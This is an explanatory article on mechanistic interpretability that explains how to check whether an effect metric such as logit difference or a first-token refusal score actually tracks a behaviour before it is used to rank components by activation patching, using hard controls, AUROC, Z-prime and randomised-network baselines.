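# Validating an Effect Metric Before Using It to Search a Model for Mechanisms

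## How researchers rank a model's components by their effect on the output

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the workings of its internal parts. Many studies in the field begin by ranking the network's *components*, the parts a researcher can alter separately, to decide which to study more closely. The researcher picks a behaviour and an *effect metric*, a single number computed from the network's output. They then alter the activity of one component at a time, run the network again, and record how far the metric moves. The components that move it most rank highest.

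A metric can change for reasons that have little to do with the behaviour, and the resulting ranking of components is then wrong. This raises the question of whether researchers should first show that the metric distinguishes cases of the behaviour from closely matched cases without it. Answering that question requires some knowledge of how a language model produces its output and how researchers intervene in that process.

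### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each logit $z_i$ and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit is 3.56 higher than another's, the first token is about 35 times as likely.

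Most language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which initially encodes the token and its place in the text. Every layer takes the stream as input and adds something to it. Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then adds transformed information from those positions to the current one according to those weights. MLP layers are small networks that process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits. Because components contribute by addition, a researcher can replace one head's contribution with a different one and let the remaining layers run as usual.

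GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019 and still the field's standard test model, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Researchers write "9.6" for head 6 of layer 9, counting layers and heads from zero.

### The running example: indirect object identification

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object; "John" is the subject and appears twice. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time. The correct name's probability averaged 49%, and its logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average. The gap between the two logits, called the *logit difference*, is the usual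 effect metric for this task.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and answering with the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that does roughly this. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task.

| Class of head | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and raise its logit |
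| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | eight heads | Take over, in varying degrees, when the name movers are out of action |
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | nine heads | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |

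The two negative name movers are *negative components*, meaning their normal activity lowers the model's score on the task. Wang and colleagues guessed that they make the model's predictions less confident and so limit the loss from confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (2023) later described both as heads that make a token less likely when the model is already on course to predict it. When 10.7 is removed, 11.10 often does the same job, which makes either head look less important than it is.

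Researchers use this circuit as an answer key for testing their search methods, and IOI is one of the four tasks in the *MIB* benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). But the key is imperfect. When Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would expose a mismatch between the circuit and the full model, they found mismatches as large as 87% of the original logit difference.

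### Activation patching

The standard intervention is *activation patching*, which replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from a run on another prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as a three-run procedure.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the *clean prompt*, which produces the behaviour: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researcher stores the output of every head.
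2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the *corrupted prompt*, a matched text that does not call for the answer "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" will do, because "John" is then the right answer.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one head's output with the stored output from the clean run. All later layers recompute from there.

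The researcher reads the effect metric $m$ in all three runs, always as Mary's logit minus John's, and computes the recovered fraction:

$$\text{recovered fraction} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and −1.5 after patching a head. The head recovers 1.5 of a possible 6, so it scores 0.25. A head that does nothing scores 0 and one that restores the clean result scores 1, but scores can fall outside this range. Negative components score below 0, and *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) measured 1.02 for head 9.9 alone. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies the formula to transformers that predict the rank of elliptic curves. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*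 (2026) uses the same three runs, scored by logit difference, on models that take images as well as text.

Patching can only reveal components that handle whatever differs between the two prompts. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", as above, and used logit difference as the metric, their search found three of the four S-inhibition heads and both negative name movers, but only one of the three name movers. When they left that word unchanged and replaced the first two names with random ones, the search found all three name movers and both negative ones, but no S-inhibition heads.

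Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, running the model on the clean prompt and inserting one activation from the corrupted run. This is called "noising", and it tests whether the behaviour needs the clean activation. Restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run, called "denoising", tests whether that activation is enough to bring the behaviour back. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use a toy circuit to explain why the two can give different results. Suppose a component C works only if A and B both work. Restoring A has no effect while B stays corrupted, but corrupting A breaks C, so only noising finds A. If C needs just one of the two, restoring either makes C work again, but corrupting only one has no effect because the other still works.

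In real models the gap is large. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ranked every head of GPT-2 small in both directions. With corrupted prompts that merely exchanged the names, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 means identical order. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt it dropped to 0.51. Head 9.9 came first in the restoring direction, adding 2.58 to the logit difference, and twelfth in the corrupting direction, where its loss cost only 0.29. They prove that the second figure equals the first plus an interaction term, which measures how far the head's influence depends on what the rest of the model is processing:

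$$\underbrace{0.294}_{\text{corrupting}} = \underbrace{2.575}_{\text{restoring}} + \underbrace{(-2.281)}_{\text{interaction}}$$

Head 9.9 has a large effect on the output when everything around it is corrupted but a small one when everything around it is intact, so its rank depends on the direction of patching, and both ranks are valid. Most current work patches in the corrupting direction, so a ranking published without a stated direction probably used that one.

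### From a sweep to a ranking

A sweep repeats the patched run for each component. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so sweeping them takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts. Researchers average each head's effect over many pairs and rank the heads by that average. Dividing every average by the same gap between clean and corrupted scores does not change the order. Munigety's sweep took about seven minutes on an ordinary processor. It ranked heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 at the top and found a strongly negative effect for 10.7, which matches the published circuit.

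Researchers then choose a cutoff for the ranking. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the *k* heads with the highest average effect, where the researcher chooses *k*. Other studies keep every component above a fixed threshold. To avoid judging plots by eye, Zhang and Nanda averaged effects over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads. This rule applies on both sides of the mean, so it can detect negative components as well as helpful ones.

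A "detected" head is one whose effect is unusual within its own sweep, because the cut-off is set from the spread of the effects in that sweep. The rule does not test whether a head's effect differs from zero. No more than a quarter of any list can lie two standard deviations or more from its mean, so at most 36 of the 144 heads can be detected. A few very large effects also widen the spread, which can keep heads with middling effects from being detected. In Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiments, every detected head belonged to the published circuit, but the sweeps missed other parts of it. Zhang and Nanda concluded that finding the whole circuit had needed a good deal of manual inspection and a more targeted kind of patching.

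### Attribution patching: a cheaper estimate

Running the model once per component is practical for 144 heads but infeasible for single neurons in a large model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters.

*Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes the recipe: run the model forward on both prompts, then run one backward pass on the corrupted prompt to get the gradient, meaning the rate at which the effect metric changes as each activation changes. For an activation $a$, the estimate is the distance between its two values times that rate:

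$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Three passes cover every component. Nanda estimates that this reduces the computation about 30,000-fold for all heads at all positions in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, on a 100-token prompt.

The gradient-based estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly between the two values. Nanda found this a decent approximation for the outputs of heads but a bad one for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer, where patching makes a bigger change. Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which the estimate misses components that matter. A head's attention may be in a flat region of the softmax, where the gradient is close to zero even though the full swap would change the attention a lot. A component may also raise the metric through one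 path and lower it through another, so that a small error in estimating either effect cancels the difference between them. They recommend using the estimates as a first filter, then confirming each entry by real patching, starting from the top of the list.

Recent checks suggest that estimates mostly identify the components with the largest effects. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares estimates with real patching in Llama-3.1-70B. The two top-20 sets overlapped by 95%, but the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60, presumably because most heads have effects near zero and their order is largely noise. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) also found 95% agreement on the top 20 heads for IOI in GPT-2. The exception was head 4.11, a known member of the circuit, which ranked 7th by real patching and 27th by the estimate. They propose computing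 an additional term for the curvature that the linear estimate ignores, but only for heads that a reliability score flags as doubtful.

None of these repairs changes the effect metric. The estimates use that metric's gradient, so even a perfect estimate would produce the same ranking as real patching, with the same flaws.

### Searching and confirming

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two uses of patching. In *exploratory patching*, researchers look for candidate components, usually by patching one at a time, with prompts that differ narrowly to isolate what each component tracks. In *confirmatory patching*, they test a hypothesis they have already stated, usually by patching many components together over a wider range of prompts. Wang and colleagues used confirmatory patching to test their circuit. They replaced the activity of every head outside it with that head's average activity on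 sentences containing three unrelated names, and the circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda argue that the choice of metric matters more in exploratory work than in confirmatory work. A confirmatory test has something close to a yes-or-no answer, and if the circuit is right, all reasonable metrics should agree. A sweep gives graded scores to hundreds or millions of components, and those scores depend on the metric. For example, a head that raises the logits of all names equally ranks high if the metric is Mary's logit alone, but has zero effect if the metric is Mary's logit minus John's. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) uses both kinds of metric in its sweeps for subject-verb agreement, scoring components by the right word's logit and by its difference from the wrong word's logit.

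The usual metrics are logit difference, probability and KL divergence (a measure of how far the whole output distribution has shifted). Zhang and Nanda found that switching among them changed which heads counted as detected. Mueller and colleagues add that no metric is perfect and that the metric helps define the task under study. A sweep will produce a ranking from any metric, even one that barely responds to the behaviour, so the researcher needs to know how well the metric tracks the behaviour before starting the search.

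## What it takes to show that a metric separates positives from hard controls

Before patching anything, a researcher can test an effect metric by computing it for the unmodified model on every prompt in two sets, one where the model shows the behaviour and one where it doesn't. If the metric tracks the behaviour, the first set should score higher. The strength of this evidence depends mostly on how the researcher chose the second set.

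### Positives, easy controls and hard controls

A *positive* is a test case in which the researcher knows that the behaviour is present. That knowledge has to come from a source other than the metric, such as a person reading the model's full answer, because otherwise the test only compares the metric with itself.

A control is a case without the behaviour. An *easy control* also differs from the positives in topic, wording or format, while a *hard control* shares those features and the possible answer tokens. In the IOI task, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is a positive, and a sentence about the weather is an easy control. Replacing the second "John" with "Anna" gives a hard control. The new prompt keeps both possible answers and the rest of the wording but repeats no name, so nothing in it makes "Mary" a better answer than "John".

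The corrupted prompt in a patching experiment is not always a hard control, so the researcher has to define the behaviour before sorting prompts into positives and controls. For example, suppose the original prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary". If the behaviour is "prefers Mary", the corrupted prompt is a control. If the behaviour is "names the indirect object", it is a positive, because the model still names the indirect object when it answers "John", even though Mary's logit minus John's is now strongly negative.

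*Separation* is how reliably the metric scores positives above controls in the model without interventions. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen control, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the positive scores higher} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{number of positives} \times \text{number of controls}}$$

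An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose five positives score 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If five easy controls all score below 0, the positive scores higher in all 25 positive-control pairs, so the AUROC is 1.0. If five hard controls instead score 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, the positive that scores 5 is above all five of them, the one that scores 4 is above four, and so on down to one. The positive then scores higher in 15 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.60.

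Both calculations use the same metric and the same positives. The perfect score shows only that the metric responds to some property that differs between the positives and the easy controls. The score of 0.60 shows that the hard controls mostly share this property, so it can't be the behaviour. A published AUROC is nearly impossible to interpret without a description of the controls.

### The comparison with laboratory screening

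Drug-discovery laboratories have a similar problem. They test large collections of compounds with an assay, a procedure that turns a biological effect into a number, and they check the assay on controls before they start. *Measurement Validity*, an online specification for interpretability research last updated in May 2026, argues that researchers should validate their instruments before drawing conclusions about a circuit, just as pharmacologists validate an assay before drawing conclusions about a drug.

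*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives a similar rule, adopted after several apparent findings turned out to be instrument failures. One instrument measured how much of a given direction in a model's activity lay within a small "moral" subspace, built from directions associated with moral content. The positive controls, moral directions left out when the subspace was built from the others, scored 0.40 to 0.47, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557. The instrument did not separate moral directions from random ones at that position in the text, so a low score there could have been mistaken for evidence that a direction had no moral content.

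Screening laboratories usually measure separation with the Z-prime factor, where $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma$ a standard deviation, and the subscripts stand for positives and controls:

$$Z' = 1 - \frac{3(\sigma_p + \sigma_c)}{|\mu_p - \mu_c|}$$

Z-prime is 0 when the bands extending three standard deviations either side of each mean just touch, and it approaches 1 as the spread shrinks relative to the gap between the means. *Facile high-throughput forward chemical genetic screening by in situ monitoring*, a plant-biology paper, grades assays above 0.5 as excellent, above 0 as acceptable and below 0 as unacceptable. The Assay Guidance Manual, a reference work for drug-discovery laboratories, recommends accepting an assay only if Z-prime is at least 0.4 on every plate of test wells.

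AUROC and Z-prime can give opposite verdicts on the same scores. Take normally distributed scores with means of 3.5 for positives and 0.5 for controls, and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{3.5 - 0.5}{\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2}}\right) \approx 0.98 \qquad\qquad Z' = 1 - \frac{3(1+1)}{3} = -1$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The metric's AUROC is nearly perfect, but its Z-prime is too low for the metric to be usable. The means would have to be ten standard deviations apart for Z-prime to reach 0.4.

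Even the standard IOI metric would probably fail. If its scores are roughly normal, Wang and colleagues' average of 3.56 and success rate of 99.3% imply a standard deviation of about 1.45. If hard controls had the same standard deviation and an average of zero, the AUROC would be about 0.96 and Z-prime about −1.4.

Z-prime is strict because screeners judge each compound on only one or a few readings. Nearly all the compounds are inactive, so even a small error rate would produce more false hits than real ones. In a patching sweep, averaging over many prompts makes overlap between individual scores matter less. Averaging 100 independent scores cuts the standard deviation tenfold, which would raise Z-prime from −1 to 0.8 in the example above. Averaging does not help if the metric has the same mean on hard controls as on positives.

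Screening laboratories don't share one standard for Z-prime. *GSSMD* (2020) criticises it for assuming normal distributions, which makes it too strict for many assays that work. ICCB-Longwood's *Data Analysis/Informatics*, a guide from a screening facility at Harvard, notes that gene-silencing screens often stay below 0.5 even under the best conditions, yet have been productive. *Genome-wide RNAi screen for genes regulating glycolytic response to vemurafenib* treats anything above 0.1 as acceptable for such screens, and warns that Z-prime works badly when the positive controls are only moderately strong. That warning also applies to language models, since many behaviours worth studying are matters of degree. ICCB-Longwood also finds that real screens rarely match the quality of pilot runs on controls, which is a reason to treat a good AUROC as an upper estimate.

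A less obvious weakness of the comparison is that Z-prime is strict about overlap but not about how hard the controls are. In the Assay Guidance Manual, the low end of the scale is the assay's background signal, such as the resting level of cells that have received no active compound, which is an easy control. An easy control is enough there because the manual assumes that the laboratory has already established the assay's biological relevance by other means. Interpretability researchers usually have no such earlier step, so they need hard controls to establish that their metric is relevant. A researcher who borrowed only the formula would get its strict limit on overlap but miss the hard controls, which matter more.

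AUROC against hard controls is the more useful number for a first check of an effect metric. The researcher should also report the difference in means, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every positive scored 0.01 above every control, the AUROC would be 1.0, but ordinary variation in a sweep could still be larger than that difference.

### Separation, damage controls and known components

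Researchers who say they have validated a metric may have done any of several things, and success at one implies little about the others.

| Check | What the researcher does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Changes the prompts and leaves the model intact | Hard controls score as high as positives |
| Damage control | Keeps the prompts and makes a meaningless edit to the model | The metric moves as much as it does for a targeted edit |
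| Known-component check | Runs the whole search on a behaviour with an established circuit | Components of that circuit rank low |
| Test of a finished circuit | Runs the model with only the proposed circuit working normally | The behaviour disappears |

Validation needs a control for damage because patching can push a network into a state that no ordinary prompt produces. A metric may separate intact prompts perfectly and still respond to damage. Logit difference, for instance, can fall towards zero because the model no longer handles names properly. Researchers should therefore compare each intervention with an arbitrary one that changes the model's activity by a similar amount, since a large edit will usually have a larger effect than a small one whatever its target. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns the evidence needed for claims about how models explain themselves, requires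 this comparison for any causal claim. Passing the test is not enough to establish the claim, and failing it shows only that the claim is "not established", because the influence could run through a pathway that the edit didn't touch.

A known-component check tests the whole search at once, including the metric, the prompts, the direction of patching and the cutoff. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, validates its discovery methods this way on a behaviour that earlier work had characterised. Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiments amount to the same check.

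AUROC is a poor summary here because circuits are small. Suppose 12 of a model's 144 heads belong to a circuit, and a ranking places them in positions 13 to 24. Each outranks 120 of the 132 other heads, so the AUROC is 0.91, but a researcher who studied the top 12 heads would find none of the circuit. *Measurement Validity* therefore also scores precision, the share of selected components that belong to the circuit.

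Known-component checks have two limits. First, researchers found the known components largely by patching, often with logit difference, so a search that uses the same metric will recover them partly because it repeats the same procedure. Second, the known components for one behaviour can't validate a metric for another. Recovering the name movers with logit difference doesn't show whether a new score tracks refusal or flattery. For a behaviour that nobody has yet explained, separation is often the only one of these checks that can test whether the metric tracks it.

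*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) gives a typical list of criteria for testing a circuit after the search has found it. Running the model through the circuit alone should preserve the behaviour. Edits inside the circuit, but not outside it, should reproduce the effect. Every component of the circuit should be necessary, and the explanation should still hold when the data change. These tests are demanding, but each needs a measure of the behaviour, usually the same metric that guided the search. If that metric tracks alarming vocabulary instead, the search can find a circuit for alarming vocabulary, and the tests can then wrongly confirm it as the circuit for the intended behaviour.

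### A refusal score read from the first token

Refusal, where a chat model declines a request, shows how these problems arise in practice. A sweep needs a number that the researcher can recompute cheaply after every intervention, and generating and reading a full answer each time is slow. A common shortcut is to score only the first token of the answer. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) adds up the probabilities of the tokens that tend to open a refusal, such as "Sorry", "Cannot" and "I":

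$$\text{refusal score}(x) = \sum_{t \in R} p(t \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the request and $R$ is the set of refusal tokens.

This score appears to separate positives from easy controls very well. *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for building and analysing dialogue systems, compared first tokens on harmful and harmless requests in Llama-3 8B Instruct. On harmful requests, "I" had an average probability of 0.95. On harmless ones, the leading token was "Here" at 0.26, so "I" must have averaged less than that. But the two sets of requests differ in subject and vocabulary as well as in whether the model refuses, and any of these differences could produce the gap.

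Hard controls for refusal are harmless requests with alarming wording. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing the safety of language models, gives the example "how to kill a Python process". Researchers have collected many such prompts to study over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 962 prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark, across ten sensitive categories, and 214 safe prompts from the XSTest benchmark.

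A researcher has to label each case by what the model did, whatever the request looks like. Harmless prompts chosen because models sometimes refuse them can't all be labeled controls, since any that the model does refuse are positives. A harmful request that the model answers is a control. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* has a second model read each full answer and classify it as a direct answer, direct refusal or indirect refusal, and counts both kinds of refusal. An indirect refusal sidesteps the request without openly declining it. It can begin with almost any word, so a first-token score may miss it.

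With the labels in place, the researcher computes the AUROC of the first-token score twice, once against ordinary requests that the model answered and once against alarming-sounding requests that it answered. The second AUROC is likely to be lower, because "I" opens "I'm happy to help" as easily as "I'm sorry". *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) traces ten refusals in which "sorry" comes at position 3 and the words that set the boundary, such as "cannot", begin at position 7. A first-token score covers only the opening token, which can be the same in a refusal and a helpful answer.

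The score can still be informative. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) sampled ten full answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each open-ended question in a benchmark on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The token that typically opens a refusal was clearly more probable on questions the model refused in most samples than on questions it never refused. All the questions share a format and a range of subjects, so this comparison is harder than the one in *SDialog*. But the result is a difference between group averages, and the two groups' scores may overlap a good deal.

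Studies of multiple-choice questions had already shown that a model's first token and its full answer can differ. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the option with the highest first-token probability to the option chosen in the model's text. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the two differed 51.4% of the time, and measured accuracy was 41.0% from the text but 34.9% from the first token. Larger models tended to match better, and Llama 2 is several generations old, so the 51.4% rate is out of date, but the mismatch may persist in any model that opens with a few words of preamble. Even first tokens trained to signal a refusal aren't fully reliable. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) trained models to begin every refusal with a special marker, but notes that the marker does not guarantee a refusal, and it used a second model to read the answers and measure refusal rates.

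One repair is to score whole phrases. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) lists a set $S$ of refusal phrases and adds up the probability that the model generates each one in full:

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_{y \in S}\ \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a model refuses one request and answers another, and the probability that its response starts with "I" is 0.8 for both. "Cannot" follows with probability 0.9 on the first request and 0.01 on the second. The first-token score is 0.8 for both requests, but the score for "I cannot" is 0.72 for the first and 0.008 for the second. However, a phrase score depends on which phrases are listed. The list in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* includes "No," and "I am an AI language model", which can also open a helpful answer, and a refusal in words outside the list scores close to zero. A phrase score therefore needs the same test on hard controls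 as the first-token score it replaces.

### Randomised networks and control tasks

Separation can also come from the prompts alone, not from anything the model has learned. Researchers first confronted this problem with probes, small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activity. High accuracy may show only that the probe is flexible enough to memorise. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. The researcher gives each word a fixed, arbitrary label and trains an identical probe to predict it. These labels have no linguistic structure, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. A probe that scores 90% on parts of speech and 85% on the arbitrary labels has a *selectivity*, the difference between the two scores, of only 5 points.

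Researchers can also randomise the model instead of the labels. They keep the architecture, replace the trained weights with random ones and repeat the analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. It takes its name from a 2009 demonstration of the same weakness in brain imaging, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time, which didn't correct for the number of tests, found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions.

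Its proposed test runs the method on the trained network and on $B$ randomised copies, then counts how many copies do at least as well:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised copies scoring at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

Twenty randomised copies of a model are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. Comparing BERT, an older language model, with 100 randomised copies changed the interpretation of some standard probing results. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of the trained model, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the randomised copies. Much of the information is already in the words themselves, and random layers pass it on.

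For an effect metric, the researcher computes the score on the same positives and controls in several copies of the model with randomised weights, keeping the labels from the trained model. If the AUROC stays well above 0.5 across the copies, the positives and controls differ in some surface feature, perhaps their length or last word, that affects the output even when the weights are random, so the controls are not hard enough. Logit difference is a fixed formula and is unlikely to pick up such patterns by accident. A metric with fitted parts, such as a trained probe, can do so much more easily, so this check matters most for fitted metrics.

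Randomised networks can test the sweep as well. If the effects of GPT-2 small's 144 heads were normally distributed noise, six or seven heads would on average pass Zhang and Nanda's two-standard-deviation rule. A sweep of a network that can't do the task would therefore still return a short list of heads. *Measurement Validity* calls for two baselines that would expose this kind of error, one from an untrained model and one from random vectors in place of the components' real activations.

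*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses, and describes correcting such artefacts as a low bar. A "refusal" metric that really responds to alarming words would easily pass the comparison with randomised copies, because only the trained model has learned which words sound alarming. Only harmless requests containing the same words would reveal the mistake.

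## Logit difference and its known failures

Logit difference is the standard effect metric for tasks with one right answer and one wrong one. *CircuitKIT* uses it by default, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes it as the generally recommended choice. For a correct token $c$ and an incorrect token $i$, it is the first token's logit minus the second's. It also equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels:

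$$\log\frac{p_c}{p_i} = \log\frac{e^{z_c}/\sum_j e^{z_j}}{e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}} = z_c - z_i$$

A logit difference of $x$ means that the correct token is $e^x$ times as likely as the incorrect one (*Distilled Circuits*, 2025).

The cancellation also removes information about the rest of the vocabulary. A ratio of 35 to 1 could mean probabilities of 49% and 1.4%, or of 0.49% and 0.014%. Wang and colleagues saw a mild case of this when they added a sentence that mentioned the subject once more. The correct name's average probability rose from 49% to 59%, but the average logit difference rose only from 3.55 to 3.64.

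### Why researchers prefer it

The main argument for logit difference is that it suits the way a transformer builds its output. The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs $o_k$, and the model computes each token's logit by multiplying that sum by a fixed vector $w$ for the token. So the difference between two logits is also a sum, with one term per component:

$$z_c - z_i \approx \frac{1}{s}\sum_k (w_c - w_i)\cdot o_k$$

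Here $s$ is a scale factor that the model computes from the whole stream just before the last step, so the sum is only approximate.

Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logit difference is a natural unit because a component can easily add a fixed amount to it, but can't easily multiply it by 1.5 or add 20 percentage points to a probability. For example, if John is the repeated name, a head that always lowers the repeated name's logit by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference between Mary and John, whatever the other heads do. The argument fails for components that respond to the model's current prediction, as the negative name movers do. It also covers only what a component writes directly to the output. In a sweep, later layers react to each patch, so the measured effects need not add up.

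Logit difference also measures partial effects. If a head raises it from −4 to −1, the model still answers "John" and its accuracy stays at zero, but the head has contributed three of the four logits needed to bring the difference to zero. Exploratory patching has to detect such contributions because usually no single component determines the answer.

The third advantage is that the researcher can choose which part of the behaviour to study by choosing the second token. Subtracting one name's logit from another's cancels the effect of any head that raises the logits of all names equally. Zhang and Nanda argue that such a head does not belong in the IOI circuit. Comparing "Mary" with "the" instead would bring it back into the ranking.

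Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics for every patch, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run. They trust logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

### What a higher score can mean

The logit difference can rise because the right answer's logit rises or because the wrong answer's logit falls. It can also rise because the patch has damaged the model. For example, if the clean run gives a logit difference of +4 and the corrupted run gives −4, three very different patches can produce the same score. The last column assumes, for illustration, that all other tokens together contribute $e^7$ to the softmax denominator in every run.

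| Run | Correct logit | Incorrect logit | Difference | Recovered fraction | Probability of correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 2 | +4 | 1 | 27% |
| Corrupted | 2 | 6 | −4 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Patch that promotes the right answer | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 21% |
| Patch that suppresses the wrong answer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| Destructive patch | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.8% |

The destructive patch scores 0.5 although the model has not recovered the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that this is a particular risk when restoring clean activations, because the corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. Any damage that pushes the output towards uniform guessing therefore lowers the wrong answer's probability most and raises the logit difference. In this example, a patch that made all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens equally likely would also score 0.5.

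The size of this false credit depends on the corrupted prompt. If that prompt contains three unrelated names, little in it favors either Mary or John, so the corrupted difference is close to zero and damage receives almost no credit. But the same prompt exaggerates the effect of damage when the researcher patches in the opposite direction, inserting corrupted activations into a clean run. A destructive patch then takes the difference from +4 to 0, which is the whole distance to the corrupted score, so the damaged component appears completely necessary.

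*Distilled Circuits* disabled the circuit that GPT-2 uses to continue number sequences, and the mean logit difference fell from 6.12 to −0.28. A value near zero means that the model gives both tokens about the same logit on average, which could result from losing that circuit or from general damage to the model. The circuit working alone kept about 81% of the logit difference, which is better evidence that these were the right components.

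Heimersheim and Nanda address this problem by looking at each answer separately. Log probabilities are safer than raw logits here because adding a constant to every logit changes the raw values without changing the output. In the table, the correct answer's probability distinguishes the promoting patch from the other two.

Suppression is harder to tell from damage, because lowering the wrong answer's logit can be a real part of the mechanism. The S-inhibition heads, for example, steer attention away from "John". A researcher can compare the patch with an arbitrary edit of similar size, or discard runs where the combined probability of the two answers is too low, although that rule would also discard the suppressing patch in this example.

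### Circuits that outperform the model

Besides being misled by damage accidentally, an automated search can exploit the metric systematically. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that starts with the full network and works back from the output, testing each connection between components. It deletes a connection if doing so worsens the chosen metric by less than a threshold. The main experiments used KL divergence, but the researchers repeated them with the metric from earlier work on each task, which for IOI was logit difference.

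Some of the resulting IOI circuits reached logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model on the same prompts. A difference of 4.11 means odds of about 61 to 1 for the right name, and a difference of 15 means odds of more than three million to one. These circuits perform the task far better than the model they are meant to explain, so they can't accurately describe it. The most extreme values occurred only in the smaller circuits.

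When a search aims for a high logit difference, its deletion rule always removes connections that lower the score. The search therefore discards negative components and keeps the helpful ones. In Conmy and colleagues' experiments, searches that used logit difference did not find the negative name movers at any threshold, whereas searches that used KL divergence found them at a very low threshold.

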